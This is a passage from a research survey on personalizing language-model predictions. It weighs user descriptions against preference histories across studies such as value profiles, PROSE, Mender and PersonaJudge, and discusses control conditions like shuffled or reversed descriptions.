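Ryu and Yanaka suggest that the film reviews may have produced better summaries because they are longer and more detailed. This explanation fits the recipes better than the books, because the book reviews are nearly as long as the film reviews. The task probably explains some of the description's poor performance on its own. The test cases come from many people, some of whom rate more generously than others. Predicting the average of a person's five earlier scores gave a rank correlation of 0.35 for books and 0.27 for recipes. None of the eight models did as well in the first experiment, even when given scores and reviews. A description that begins "I like" doesn't show how generously a person rates, and it shows little about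 what the person dislikes. Ryu and Yanaka print a description of someone who likes recipes that are easy to adapt, next to a review with the complaint that a whiskey steak tasted only of whiskey.

The losses in the combined condition need another explanation, because that prompt contained the scores. Perhaps the predictor gave the short summary more weight than the reviews it came from.

In a later experiment in the same paper, Ryu and Yanaka tested a summary without the fixed opening. They first had the model write an imaginary review of the new item in the person's voice, then rate the item. This raised the rank correlation in 15 of 24 combinations and helped the smaller models most. For Llama 3.1 8B on recipes, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but for GPT-4.1 on films it fell from 0.44 to 0.39. They then added a written analysis of the person's preferences to this prompt for Llama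 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and found no consistent improvement. For these small models, writing out how the person would react to the item seems to have been more useful than a general account of their taste.

### Descriptions of writing style

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used writing samples instead of choices. Their method, PROSE, starts with a text the user has written, such as an email based on notes. A model writes its own version from the same notes, compares it with the user's, and describes what the user does differently. It then writes another version that follows the description and corrects the description, for up to five rounds. Finally, it splits the description into separate preferences ("use emojis") and deletes those that the user's other relevant texts do not support.

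GPT-4o simulated five users for article summaries and four for emails, writing each user's texts according to a fixed list of preferences. It also scored how far a new text showed each preference on the user's list, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly exhibits it). Averaged over both tasks and four models, texts written without information about the user scored −1.00. Texts written with the description alone scored 1.07, those with the writing samples alone 1.37, and those with both 1.49.

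The gain from combining them depended on the task:

| Model | Summaries, samples only | Summaries, both | Emails, samples only | Emails, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.67 |

All four models wrote better emails when the description was added to the samples, but only GPT-4o wrote better summaries. GPT-4o also simulated the users and judged the results, which may have given it an advantage. Human judgments give some support for adding the description, as sixteen participants preferred texts from the combined condition to samples-only texts 69.4% of the time.

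Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues offer a reason for the gain. Writing samples were better at conveying overall form, such as the style of a tweet, while descriptions were better at conveying tone, such as sharp criticism. When the models tried to describe form, they tended to list its parts, such as emojis and hashtags.

They also gave the models the users' true preferences, which are only about 120 characters long. This raised the average score to 1.83, well above the score with samples and a derived description together. The models could follow a good description, and the difficulty was writing one. PROSE's descriptions averaged only 1.49 for similarity to the true preferences, on a scale from 0 to 4. Real people's tastes are unlikely to fit as neatly into a short list, so an accurate description may be worth less outside a simulation.

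These results don't transfer directly to predicting choices. In PROSE, a text earns points for showing each listed preference, and the samples are the same kind of text the model has to produce. A predictor of choices gets two finished answers, usually written by other models, and has to judge which one the person would prefer, even if one has the right tone and the other the right length.

### Newer work

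The predictors in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may make better use of a history but also write better descriptions. Several projects from 2026 include both histories and descriptions, but in separate conditions. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalized language models, lists a prompt with the user's whole history and a prompt with a profile summarized from past dialogues as separate baselines. Besides its history-only prompt, *EpiPersona* has one that starts from a written account of the user's stable preferences, from which the model works out which ones matter in the current conversation.

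Other work from 2026 addresses weaknesses in the descriptions. *Less Is Personal* (2026) warns that a fixed profile may lose details that matter only for certain requests, and instead selects a few of the user's past records for each request. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains the model that writes the profile, rewarding it according to how well a small model with fixed weights can use the profile to distinguish the user's interactions from other people's, and can match a given interaction to the right profile. A profile saying that the user values helpful answers would earn little reward, because it fits everyone. But the reward depends on how well the profile identifies the user on its own, so it doesn't specifically favor including information that a predictor would miss in the history.

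## Models trained separately on each kind of input

When a prompted model predicts worse with a description than without one, the description may be useless, or the model may be giving it too much weight. Training a separate copy of the model for each condition makes it easier to tell which, because each copy can learn how much to rely on its input. The copies also learn what most people choose, so any remaining difference between them should come from the information each input contains about the individual.

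The drawback is that the result depends on the training as well as the input. A copy may do badly with descriptions because its training data covered too few people, and the inputs might rank differently with another model family. Training is also expensive. Sorensen and colleagues needed more than 650 training runs for their study of value profiles, and used only Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini models.

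### How the value profile experiment works

The six datasets contain survey opinions, moral judgements, judgements of hateful or toxic text, and choices between chatbot answers. The procedure was the same for each:

1. The researchers divided the raters at random into a training half and a test half, so every test prediction concerned someone new to the predictor.
2. They divided each person's ratings at random into a fitting set and an evaluation set, with at least two ratings in each.
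3. A writer read the fitting set and listed the person's likely values. The writers were two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of them received any training for the task.
4. Copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma base model learned to predict the training raters' evaluation ratings, each from one kind of input: a profile, demographic data, some of the fitting ratings, or nothing.
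5. Each copy predicted the test raters' evaluation ratings. The usable information in an input is the amount by which it lowered the loss compared with the copy that got nothing.

The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the raters.

The researchers left the writer untrained partly to keep the profiles readable. A writer trained together with the predictor could start using odd phrases that predict ratings for no reason a reader could see. To check that the predictor used the profiles' ordinary meaning, the researchers showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities and asked which belonged together. Gemini matched them correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and 90 to 96% of the time on the other datasets. These were easy cases, because the researchers had picked profiles that led to very different predictions.

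The trained copies had better accuracy and calibration than the same model with only a prompt. Some of this benefit carried over between datasets. For each of the six datasets, the researchers averaged the weights of the copies trained on the other five, and the resulting model had the same or lower loss on that dataset than the untrained base model.

### Ratings first, then profiles, then demographics

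The table gives the usable information in each input in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Gemini generated the profiles. The column for earlier ratings uses the largest number of ratings the researchers tried, which was 32 for OpinionQA, the hate speech data and ValuePrism, 16 for DICES, and 8 for Habermas and PRISM.

| Dataset | Ratings in dataset | Demographics | Profile | Earlier ratings | Profile as share of earlier ratings |
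|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US survey answers) | 731,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech judgements | 37,000 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES (toxicity judgements) | 65,000 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 199,000 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas (UK political opinions) | 3,100 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| PRISM (chatbot answers) | 8,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

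On the four large datasets, earlier ratings were the most informative input. Profiles kept more than 70% of the ratings' usable information, and models trained on profiles were only 0.6 to 2 percentage points less accurate than those trained on ratings. Demographics were the least informative input except on OpinionQA, where they were more informative than profiles. Much of that advantage came from political ideology, which contributed 0.091 nats by itself.

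The figures for the two small datasets are too noisy to interpret. In PRISM, accuracy was 60.4% for profiles and 58.0% for ratings, with overlapping margins of error, so the results do not establish that a profile holds more than twice as much usable information as the ratings, as the PRISM row implies. Two earlier ratings also appeared to be less useful than one. Another set of PRISM runs used a single survey answer, about indirect use of language models, and had an average loss of 0.833. Giving each option a 50% probability would have produced a loss of 0.693, so at least one of those runs probably went wrong. These problems are unfortunate because PRISM is the only one of the six datasets that concerns choices between chatbot answers.

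The 70% figure probably overstates how much the profiles kept. Sorensen and colleagues say that the profiles came from the same ratings as the largest set of examples, but according to their reproducibility notes, the writer received the whole fitting set, while the predictor received at most the first 32 ratings, or the first 16 in DICES. DICES has about 400 ratings per person, so a typical writer would have received around 200. Some of the information counted as kept may therefore have come from ratings that the predictor never received.

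The quality of the writer also matters, even when the predictor is trained. On the hate speech data, profiles by the smallest writer kept 18% of the usable information, against 76% for Gemini's. On DICES, profiles by the 27-billion-parameter writer made predictions worse than they were with no information, raising the loss from 0.668 to 0.706. Demographic data did no harm on the same dataset, so the predictor had learned to ignore the useless demographic data but not the useless profiles. This may be because DICES has only 160 raters, of whom 80 were available for training. A predictor could memorize which ratings go with the wording of those 80 profiles, which would make its predictions about new people worse.

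A person's own profile wasn't always the best one for them. In a further experiment, the researchers reduced the profiles to eight and gave each person whichever one best predicted their fitting ratings. On DICES, these shared profiles kept 93% of the usable information, compared with 71% for individual ones. Choosing a ready-made profile by how well the predictor performed with it evidently recovered information that Gemini had left out when summarizing the ratings.

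### The condition missing from the value profile experiment

The appendices report results for many more inputs, including single demographic variables and profiles combined with demographics, but none for a copy of the predictor trained on both a profile and earlier ratings. Adding demographics to the profile barely changed the loss on the hate speech data and DICES, where demographics were useless, and lowered it on OpinionQA, where they were informative. A copy trained on both profiles and ratings would therefore probably do about as well as the copy trained on ratings alone, or better.

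The size of the improvement is unknown. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a stronger model than the predictor, so its profiles might help even though they contain less usable information than the ratings. On DICES, a gain could also come from the extra ratings that only Gemini received.

ValuePrism shows how much an exact description could add. Each of its "raters" is a value, right or duty rather than a person, so the text of that value describes the rater perfectly. A predictor trained on this text reached 80.1% accuracy and a loss of 0.493, compared with 77.9% and 0.547 with 32 ratings. A predictor given both could match the lower loss by ignoring the ratings, so adding an exact description to the ratings should reduce the loss by at least 0.05 nats. Adding Gemini's profile to the exact text lowered the loss only slightly, to 0.491. A description can therefore be more informative than 32 ratings, at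 least when a short text determines the judgements, but it is difficult to work out the right description from the ratings.

### A recommender trained on both

Ryan and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuned reward models also lacked a necessary condition, history alone. Paischer, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Discerning with LLM-Enhanced Generative Retrieval*, trained a predictor under all three conditions. Their recommender, Mender, predicts the next item in a customer's sequence of purchases or reviews. Llama 3 70B writes five short preferences based on the customer's earlier reviews and descriptions of the items. Mender then takes one of these preferences and a list of up to 20 recent items, and generates a code that identifies the next item.

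For beauty products on Amazon, the researchers trained one version of Mender on preferences alone, one on item descriptions alone and one on both. The version trained on both did best. There are two problems with treating this as direct evidence that a derived description adds to a history.

The first is that the writer had read the customer's reviews, while Mender received only item descriptions. The preferences could therefore contain information missing from Mender's version of the history, such as a complaint about a strong smell.

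The second, more serious problem is that the researchers showed Mender whichever of the five preferences was most similar to the item it had to predict. Suppose a customer has bought shampoo, nail varnish and perfume. If the next purchase is a perfume, Mender is likely to get the preference about perfume. A shop could not choose this way, because it doesn't know the next purchase. The choice among five texts depends on the answer and can convey up to log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits about it. Paischer and colleagues argue that nothing leaks, since the preferences were written from earlier items only. But they acknowledge something close to this problem when they describe a harder test, in which the model gets all five preferences. They note that one of the five helps to identify the right item because it was matched to that item.

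Two of their baselines allow a rough check. TIGER, an existing recommender, takes only the sequence of items as input. The researchers also trained an extended version whose vocabulary includes ordinary words, so it can take preferences as input too. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right item was among the top ten recommendations.

| Dataset | TIGER, history only | Extended version, matched preference | Extended version, all five preferences |
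|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, sports | 3.77 | 3.92 | 3.29 |
| Amazon, beauty | 6.81 | 6.97 | 5.04 |
| Amazon, toys | 6.00 | 5.44 | 4.41 |
| Steam (video games) | 19.30 | 20.00 | 16.42 |

Even with the matching, the preference added at most 0.7 points, and it made the recommendations worse on the toys dataset. With all five preferences, the extended version did worse than TIGER on every dataset.

The preferences may still have been useful. The extended version was trained with one preference at a time, so five were an unfamiliar input. It also had no language pretraining and had to learn language from the shopping data. Mender starts from a pretrained language model, and it ranked the right item in the top ten 9.37% of the time on beauty products. But Mender also receives the items as text, which improves the recommendations by itself, so the preferences can't account for all of its lead over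 TIGER. A fairer experiment would choose the preference without using the next item, and give both versions of the recommender the reviews.

### Profiles in a streaming service

Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, tested descriptions on 10,000 users of a commercial service with about 240,000 films, television programmes and sports broadcasts. A text encoder turned each item's title and description into a vector, a list of numbers that places items with similar descriptions close together. The researchers then represented each user in four ways:

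- Centroid is the average of the vectors of everything the user has watched.
- TemporalCentroid mixes that average with a second one for recent viewing.
- Narrative is a language model's summary of the user's whole viewing history, which the same encoder turns into a vector.
- TemporalNarrative mixes the vectors of two such summaries, one of recent viewing and one of lasting tastes.

For each representation, the researchers trained a small network to score items for a user. They held everything else constant, so the experiment directly compares a written summary with a numerical one. It has no condition that combines the two, and the network receives the written summary only as a vector.

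The written summaries did worse overall than Centroid. The share of each user's later viewing that appeared among the top ten recommendations was 31% lower for Narrative and 22% lower for TemporalNarrative. Among the top 100, it was 9% lower for both. The researchers report relative changes because the service keeps the actual figures confidential.

The exception was a group of 1,761 users, called Explorers, who watched nothing in the test period that had appeared in their earlier history. For this group, Narrative's share among the top 100 was 9.5% higher than Centroid's, and TemporalNarrative's was 11.4% higher. The gains in the top ten were larger, at 19% and 14%, but not statistically significant. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that averaging watched items favors similar items, while a summary captures broader themes that also apply to new ones.

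Popularity might also explain the result. Narrative recommended more popular items than Centroid did, and its top-ten lists covered about 80% less of the catalogue. A popular programme is a reasonable guess at what new programme someone will watch next, whatever their tastes. Comparison with a single list of the most popular programmes, identical for everyone, would have shown how much of the gain came from tailoring recommendations to the individual user.

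The Explorer label also partly reflects the length of a user's history. The test period is the last 10% of that history, so someone with a short history has few test items and few chances to repeat an item. Explorers did tend to have shorter histories. The label depends on what people watch later, so the service can't apply it in advance. The researchers propose predicting it from the length and variety of a user's history, then paying for written summaries only where they are likely to help.

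Whatever the cause, the written summary worked better for some users and the average for others. A network that received both vectors might learn when to rely on each.

### Training the writer as well

In the studies above, an ordinary prompted model wrote the descriptions. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tr
ained a model to write descriptions and use them. FSPO personalizes a chatbot's answers using a few of the user's earlier choices. The model can first write a description of the user from those choices, then answer the new question with both the choices and the description in its prompt.

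The training users are synthetic, and each has a known description. The model writes several descriptions of each user, and training favours those closer in meaning to the known one. At test time, the model is given only the user's choices, but it has learned from many other users which kinds of people make which choices. If writing a description helps, the benefit may come from this additional training or from the extra computation, as well as from having the text in the prompt.

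Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two answers provide at most N bits, enough to distinguish 2^N kinds of user, so four choices can distinguish at most 16. A few choices therefore can't establish every trait of a user like their synthetic example, a 30-year-old man from California who is family-oriented and loves to travel. The model has to infer the rest from which traits usually occur together in its training data. This should work well for synthetic users from the same source, and less well for real people.

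The researchers say the step recovers the performance they get with the true description. FSPO's answers beat those of an unpersonalized model 87% of the time for synthetic users and 70% for real people. These win rates reflect the choices, the training and the description together, so they don't show how much the description contributed.

*EpiPersona* also trains a model to write descriptions, but stores information about the user as vectors instead of text. The model turns the user's earlier choices into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest one from a limited set shared by all users. It uses the resulting vectors to write a description of what the user probably wants in the current conversation. A separate, prompted model uses that description to predict the user's choice.

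The tests on PRISM compare the full vector method with other ways of using the history. With GPT-OSS-120B as the predictor, accuracy was 56.3% without any information about the user, 56.5% with five retrieved earlier choices and 57.5% with a general written description. The margins of error are about 1.3 points, so these three scores are hard to tell apart. The full vector method reached 59.4%. When an 8-billion-parameter writer model of the same kind was given a written description of the user instead of the vectors, accuracy was 57.0%. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 66.1% with the vectors and 62.5% with the written description, but the margins of error there are about four points.

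The PRISM gap suggests that a written summary loses some of the information in users' choices, and that a trained model can keep more of it in vectors. But users can't read or correct those vectors, so the vectors lack one of the main advantages of a description.

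## Descriptions that people state themselves

Almost all the descriptions in the last two sections came from a record of the person's behaviour. By the data processing inequality, such descriptions cannot add information that the record lacks, but people who describe themselves can.

People can also be wrong about themselves. Nora may sincerely believe she wants both sides of a political question, then keep picking the answer that agrees with her. She may leave out a criterion because she takes it for granted. Or she may describe the person she wants to be, like the people Sanner and colleagues mention who intend to choose healthy food and then don't. An experiment with stated descriptions therefore measures the benefit of the new information minus the harm from such errors.

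### Ratings and choices in consumer research

Market researchers were comparing stated and inferred preferences decades before language models existed. In conjoint analysis, people choose between whole products, or rank or rate them, and researchers use a statistical model to infer how much each feature mattered. These answers correspond to the preference history. In the self-explicated method, researchers ask people how much they like each version of a feature and how much the feature matters to them. These ratings are in effect a stated description in numbers. Hybrid models use both kinds of answer. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) list all three among the methods then available.

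Suppose Nora is buying a camera. She divides 100 points among its features according to their importance and gives 40 to resolution. She rates four megapixels at 7, on a scale where her favourite resolution scores 10 and her least favourite 0. Four megapixels is therefore worth 40 × 7/10 = 28 points. The researcher adds up the points for all the features of each camera and predicts that she will choose the one with the highest total.

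Researchers developed hybrids partly because people find it hard to compare whole products that have many features. Green and Krieger (1996), in *Individualized Hybrid Models for Conjoint Analysis*, compared four hybrids in an industry study with 15 product attributes. According to Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, the evidence is mixed on whether hybrids predict better than either conjoint analysis or ratings alone.

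Netzer and Srinivasan tested two hybrids on 99 people, most of them students. Each person first ranked two sets of four digital cameras, and the researchers held out these rankings to test the predictions. Participants then rated the versions and the importance of 12 features, and compared 21 pairs of partly described cameras. Adding the comparisons to the ratings made the predictions slightly, but not significantly, worse. Srinivasan and Park (1997) also found no improvement when they added a conjoint exercise on each person's most important features to the ratings.

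These experiments show what choices add to a description, not what a description adds to choices. The camera study had no condition with the comparisons alone. Including one would have been hard because the 12 features had 42 versions in total, which leaves 30 values to estimate for each person from only 21 comparisons. With a longer history, the choices might have added more and the ratings less.

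The form of the question mattered more than the extra comparisons. When people rate features one at a time, they tend to call all of them important, because nothing makes them choose between features. Netzer and Srinivasan therefore had another 52 people rank the features by importance, then divide 100 points between two features at a time, for about 18 pairs each. Predictions from these answers identified the person's favourite of four cameras 61% of the time, compared with roughly 40 to 45% for the hybrids and 25% for guessing. Netzer and Srinivasan developed the new method themselves, but it also beat one of the hybrids in a second study, on laptops.

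A better way of combining ratings and choices might have helped the hybrids. Sawtooth Software, which sells one of them, reports improvements of 3 to 12% from a statistical method that also draws on other people's answers. But in *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, Green and Helsen (1989) tested two earlier methods of averaging across people, and neither predicted better than ordinary conjoint analysis of each person's own answers.

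A rating form covers every feature, which is an advantage over a written description. Someone who describes an ideal camera in a paragraph may forget to mention the price.

### Describing films and naming favourites

Sanner and colleagues compared the three conditions using a language model and free-text descriptions. Their 153 participants wrote a short paragraph about the films they like, named five favourites, and later rated 40 films each. Twenty were random picks from lists of popular and less popular films. The other twenty came from two recommender systems, one using the favourites and one using the description.

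A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters ranked the films using the five titles, the description or both. The researchers tried three styles of prompt: bare text for the model to continue, full sentences, and a version that began with examples from three other people. The table gives nDCG for the top ten films.

| Films ranked | Prompt | Favourites only | Description only | Both | Added value |
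|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | Bare text | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.639 | +0.029 |
| Random picks | Sentences | 0.631 | 0.626 | 0.634 | +0.003 |
| Random picks | Three examples | 0.636 | 0.650 | 0.640 | +0.004 |
| Not yet seen | Bare text | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.568 | +0.005 |
| Not yet seen | Sentences | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.582 | +0.011 |
| Not yet seen | Three examples | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.570 | −0.002 |

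The description raised the score in five of the six rows, but only one gain was much larger than 0.01, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.03 to 0.04. Sanner and colleagues conclude that combining the description with the history seems to bring little benefit. Comparing the two prompts person by person might have confirmed or ruled out a gain of 0.01.

There was also little room for improvement. On the random picks, ranking the films by popularity, in the same order for everyone, scored 0.624, while the best prompt scored 0.650. So the favourites and the descriptions gave the model little information about individual taste.

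The descriptions were probably too general to add much. Participants took a median of 67 seconds to write one, and the median length was 241 characters. One person explained that comedies are fun to watch with friends and family, which identifies little more than a genre that five favourite comedies would also have identified. The descriptions that participants wrote with their favourites on the screen worked no better. However, the first description took less than half as long as naming five films, which took 174 seconds, so it could be a quick substitute when there is no history.

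Participants also described the films they dislike, which a list of favourites can't show. Adding these dislikes brought no meaningful improvement. However, in the description-only condition, the scores and margins of error with and without dislikes are identical to three decimal places on all four sets of films, which suggests a mistake in the experiment or in the table.

### Survey answers and political identity

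A small gain is easier to detect in a survey with many questions. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) used OpinionQA, the US survey data that Sorensen and colleagues later used for value profiles. They sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics. They used a fifth of each person's answers, up to 16, as the history, and a version of GPT-3 predicted the rest.

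Instead of a written description, the model received facts that people had given about themselves, such as age, income, political party and ideology. These facts make a limited description because most of them don't describe what the person values. An ideology such as "conservative" comes closest. But the facts aren't derived from the answers in the history.

The model predicted 43% of answers correctly with no information about the person and 47% with the stated facts. Accuracy was 52% with the eight earlier answers most relevant to the question, and 54% with those answers and the facts together. With only three earlier answers, adding the facts raised accuracy from 51% to 53%. The facts therefore added four points on their own but two when combined with the history, which suggests that the earlier answers already implied about half of the useful information in the facts.

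Each score has a published margin of about one point at 99% confidence. These margins are probably a little too narrow, because they treat all answers as independent when many come from the same person. The scores are also rounded to whole points, so the true gain in this sample could be between one and three points.

Which earlier answers the model received mattered at least as much as the stated facts. When the model received the facts and all the earlier answers, it scored 51%, three points less than with the facts and the eight most relevant answers. An experimenter who used the full history as the baseline might have credited the facts with a gain that came from selecting more relevant answers.

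### Spoken reasons for single judgements

People can also explain individual choices instead of describing their taste in general. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot answers. Some judged which answer was more helpful, others judged which was less harmful, and ten did both. Each person made 100 judgements per task and could choose either answer or "neutral". Afterwards, they watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud.

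Four language models then predicted each person's other judgements from one to eight examples. Each example contained the judgement alone or with the spoken reasons, a log of clicks and reading times, or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all models and numbers of examples.

| Information about the person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Judgements | 48.9 | 50.1 |
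| Judgements and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Judgements and logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judgements, reasons and logs | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Adding reasons to the judgements raised accuracy by 1.6 points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness. For helpfulness, judgements alone raised accuracy by only half a point, so most of the gain came when reasons were added. Accuracy levelled off after four examples, so a longer list of judgements without reasons would probably not have produced the same gain.

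The largest gain that He and colleagues report is 9.9 points, for harmlessness, when comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given eight examples with reasons, with a judge that had no information about the person. This gain includes the contribution of the judgements in the examples, and luck probably inflated it because it is the best result out of 64 configurations. Accuracy improved far less when the researchers used another person's examples, but this changed the judgements as well as the reasons, so it can't show that the reasons had to come from the right person.

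Even with the reasons, the models did no better than always predicting a person's most common label. The annotator disagreed with the group in about a fifth of cases. In those cases, the models got the label right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels.

The reasons also differ from a general description like Nora's because each concerns one pair of answers. Film reviews, which each concern one film, also helped the predictors in Ryu and Yanaka's first experiment. These results show that people's own words can add to a record of their choices, but a general statement of values might not have the same effect.

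### Naming the features that mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that asks people to explain their choices. In the main task, a person compares two mushrooms that differ in features such as colour, smell and weight. The person picks one, says which version of each feature they prefer, and describes in words which features mattered to the choice.

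The method assumes that any feature the person doesn't mention was irrelevant, and uses this assumption to create more training data. If someone prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one and mentions only colour, the program swaps the weights and adds a comparison in which the light green mushroom beats the heavy red one. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, the program can swap any combination of the other five, which produces up to 31 extra comparisons from a single answer.

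With simulated users, models trained on choices and explanations learned the user's preferences from fewer comparisons than models trained on choices alone. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered. Training on both also worked better than training on choices alone for flight bookings, where real people had written the descriptions and GPT-4 had turned them into lists of relevant features. The result was the same in a study where 36 people answered questions about mushrooms, 12 for each type of question.

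These experiments directly test adding stated information to a history, but the participants weren't reporting their own tastes. The researchers gave them a scoring rule and taught them to calculate how good each mushroom was. The flight descriptions likewise explained preferences that an earlier study had assigned to their writers. People can evidently report a criterion they have in front of them, but these experiments couldn't show how well people know the criteria behind their own choices.

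The assumption about unmentioned features could also do harm outside such a task. If Nora says that she chose an answer because it opened with the recommendation, she probably won't add that the recommendation has to be correct. The program would then create comparisons that favor a wrong answer because it opens with the recommendation. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that the feature never matters. A swap can still be wrong if people leave out something obvious.

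### When the model makes poor use of a description

An accurate description helps only if the predictor can apply it. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of a decision to write detailed instructions for it, then rank the best options. Two of the four decisions were about flights, one was about headphones and one was about a university's exam timetable. Language models then searched for the best option, with or without the instructions.

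The benefit depended on the model. In one search method, which works like a tournament, the model picks the best item from each of several small batches and then compares the winners. With this method, the instructions improved Llama 3.3 70B's selections on all four decisions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, most settings showed no clear difference. Jovine and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a relatively small model built for efficiency, may use the text less reliably.

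This experiment has no history-only condition, so it doesn't measure what the instructions would add to a history. It may also underestimate how much the instructions help on their own, because the prompt without them already included some information about what the person wanted. That prompt defined the features of each option, and many of the definitions for flights and timetables included the words "lower is better".

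The conditions were otherwise favourable to descriptions. The instructions were much longer than a typical self-description, and their writers ranked the options with those same priorities in mind. Yet when the researchers asked other people to choose using the instructions, many of those people's first choices were missing from the writer's ranked list. Only four people's choices could be compared on each decision, but the mismatch suggests that even careful instructions leave some preferences unstated, which a few of the writer's earlier choices might have revealed.

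## Shuffled, mismatched and corrupted descriptions as controls

A description can raise a predictor's accuracy even if it contains no information about the person. The extra text may lead the model to compare the two answers more carefully, or a phrase such as "values clear answers" may steer it towards what most people like. To test these explanations, researchers replace the description with a control text that shares some of its properties, while keeping the history and test case the same.

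### Six replacements for one description

Nora's derived description was "short, direct replies that open with the recommendation. The person has little patience for background." The table lists six controls for it, from the loosest, which keeps only the description's length, to the strictest, which keeps almost everything except the criterion.

| Control | Example | Explanation it rules out if the real description does better |
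|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler of equal length | "The library opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Saturdays. Bring a card." | Any extra text helps |
| Description of the average user | "accurate, clear replies that answer the question. The person likes a reasonable amount of detail." | The text only conveys what most people like |
| Random other person's description | "playful stories with a surprising end. The person enjoys odd characters." | Any description of an individual helps |
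| Description of a person with similar content | "full explanations that compare the options before recommending one. The person wants the reasons." | The text only conveys what people with such questions want |
| Scrambled words | "patience the short for recommendation has replies background direct little that person with open the" | Single words are enough |
| Reversed criterion | "long replies that build up to the recommendation. The person wants plenty of background." | The predictor ignores what the description states |

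The person in the fourth row also asked about stains, train tickets and phone contracts, but chose different answers.

A predictor may still guess what Nora wants from a scrambled description, because "short" and "direct" mean much the same in any order. If it predicts her choices as well with the scrambled text as with the original, word order didn't matter, but the description may still be informative.

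Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used several controls of this kind in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* Their prompts for 40 difficult tasks contained solved examples, to which they added explanations of the answers. The controls were explanations with scrambled words, true statements that explained nothing, and explanations that belonged to other examples of the same task. The last control keeps the style, topic and vocabulary, and breaks only the link between an example and its explanation. Real explanations helped large models more than the controls did, but did not help small models.

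### How random swaps and reversals can mislead

A random person's description can be too easy to beat. The person in the third row writes fiction with a chatbot, and a taste for odd characters doesn't help predict a choice between two answers about bus fares. Nora's description would predict better simply because it concerns practical answers. Using the description of someone who asks similar questions removes that advantage.

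Somebody else's description can also do harm, which makes the real one look better than it is. Let L(C) be the log loss with the history alone, L(C, D) the loss with the history and the person's own description, and L(C, D′) the loss with the history and another person's. The added value of the description then has two parts:

$$L(C)-L(C,D)=\big[L(C)-L(C,D')\big]+\big[L(C,D')-L(C,D)\big].$$

The first bracket is the benefit of adding a stranger's description to the prompt, and the second is the further benefit of using the right person's instead. Suppose the loss is 0.65 with the history alone and 0.60 with Nora's description added, so the added value is 0.05. If a stranger's description gives 0.63, the two parts are 0.02 and 0.03. But if the stranger's description makes the predictions worse and gives 0.70, the parts are −0.05 and 0.10. A researcher who compared only the two descriptions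 would then report twice the true added value.

Nora's description could even lead to better predictions than the stranger's but worse ones than the history alone. For example, the loss could be 0.65 with the history alone, 0.68 with her description added and 0.75 with the stranger's added. An experiment that uses a mismatched description as a control therefore still needs the history-only condition.

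Reversed descriptions have a different problem, because they mostly test whether the predictor follows the text. It can follow a false description as readily as a true one. Suppose that the history alone gives 60% accuracy and that adding real descriptions raises this to 62%. If the predictor always follows the description, reversing every description flips every prediction, and accuracy falls to 38%. The real descriptions then beat the reversed ones by 24 points, although they add only two points to the history. A large drop therefore shows that the predictor uses the description, but it is weak evidence of how much the description adds to the history.

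### Two descriptions that demand opposite answers

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built reversals into the test data in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Each case in their preference-reversal data combines one request and two answers with two statements of what matters, and switching the statement reverses which answer is better.

The two answers about free buses could form such a pair. "Wants the recommendation first" points to answer A, and "wants both sides of a political question" points to answer B. A predictor that ignores the description makes the same prediction both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right. Its accuracy is 50% whether it picks the answer most people would like or the longer one. Pitis and colleagues found that existing preference models benefited from the added context but didn't make full use of it.

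Like a reversed description, these pairs measure how well a predictor applies a criterion, because the dataset's makers chose criteria that settle the comparison. A more informative test could use two real people who made opposite choices in the same comparison, giving the predictor each person's own history and description. This is possible with survey questions or toxicity judgements, where many people rate the same items. It is harder with chatbot conversations, because people usually write their own questions.

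### Other people's reviews beside a person's scores

Ryu and Yanaka shuffled the reviews in the film data to test whether a person's own reviews had helped their predictors because they contained information about that person. The prompt still contained the person's five earlier scores, but each score came with an unrelated review by somebody else. They ran this test with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

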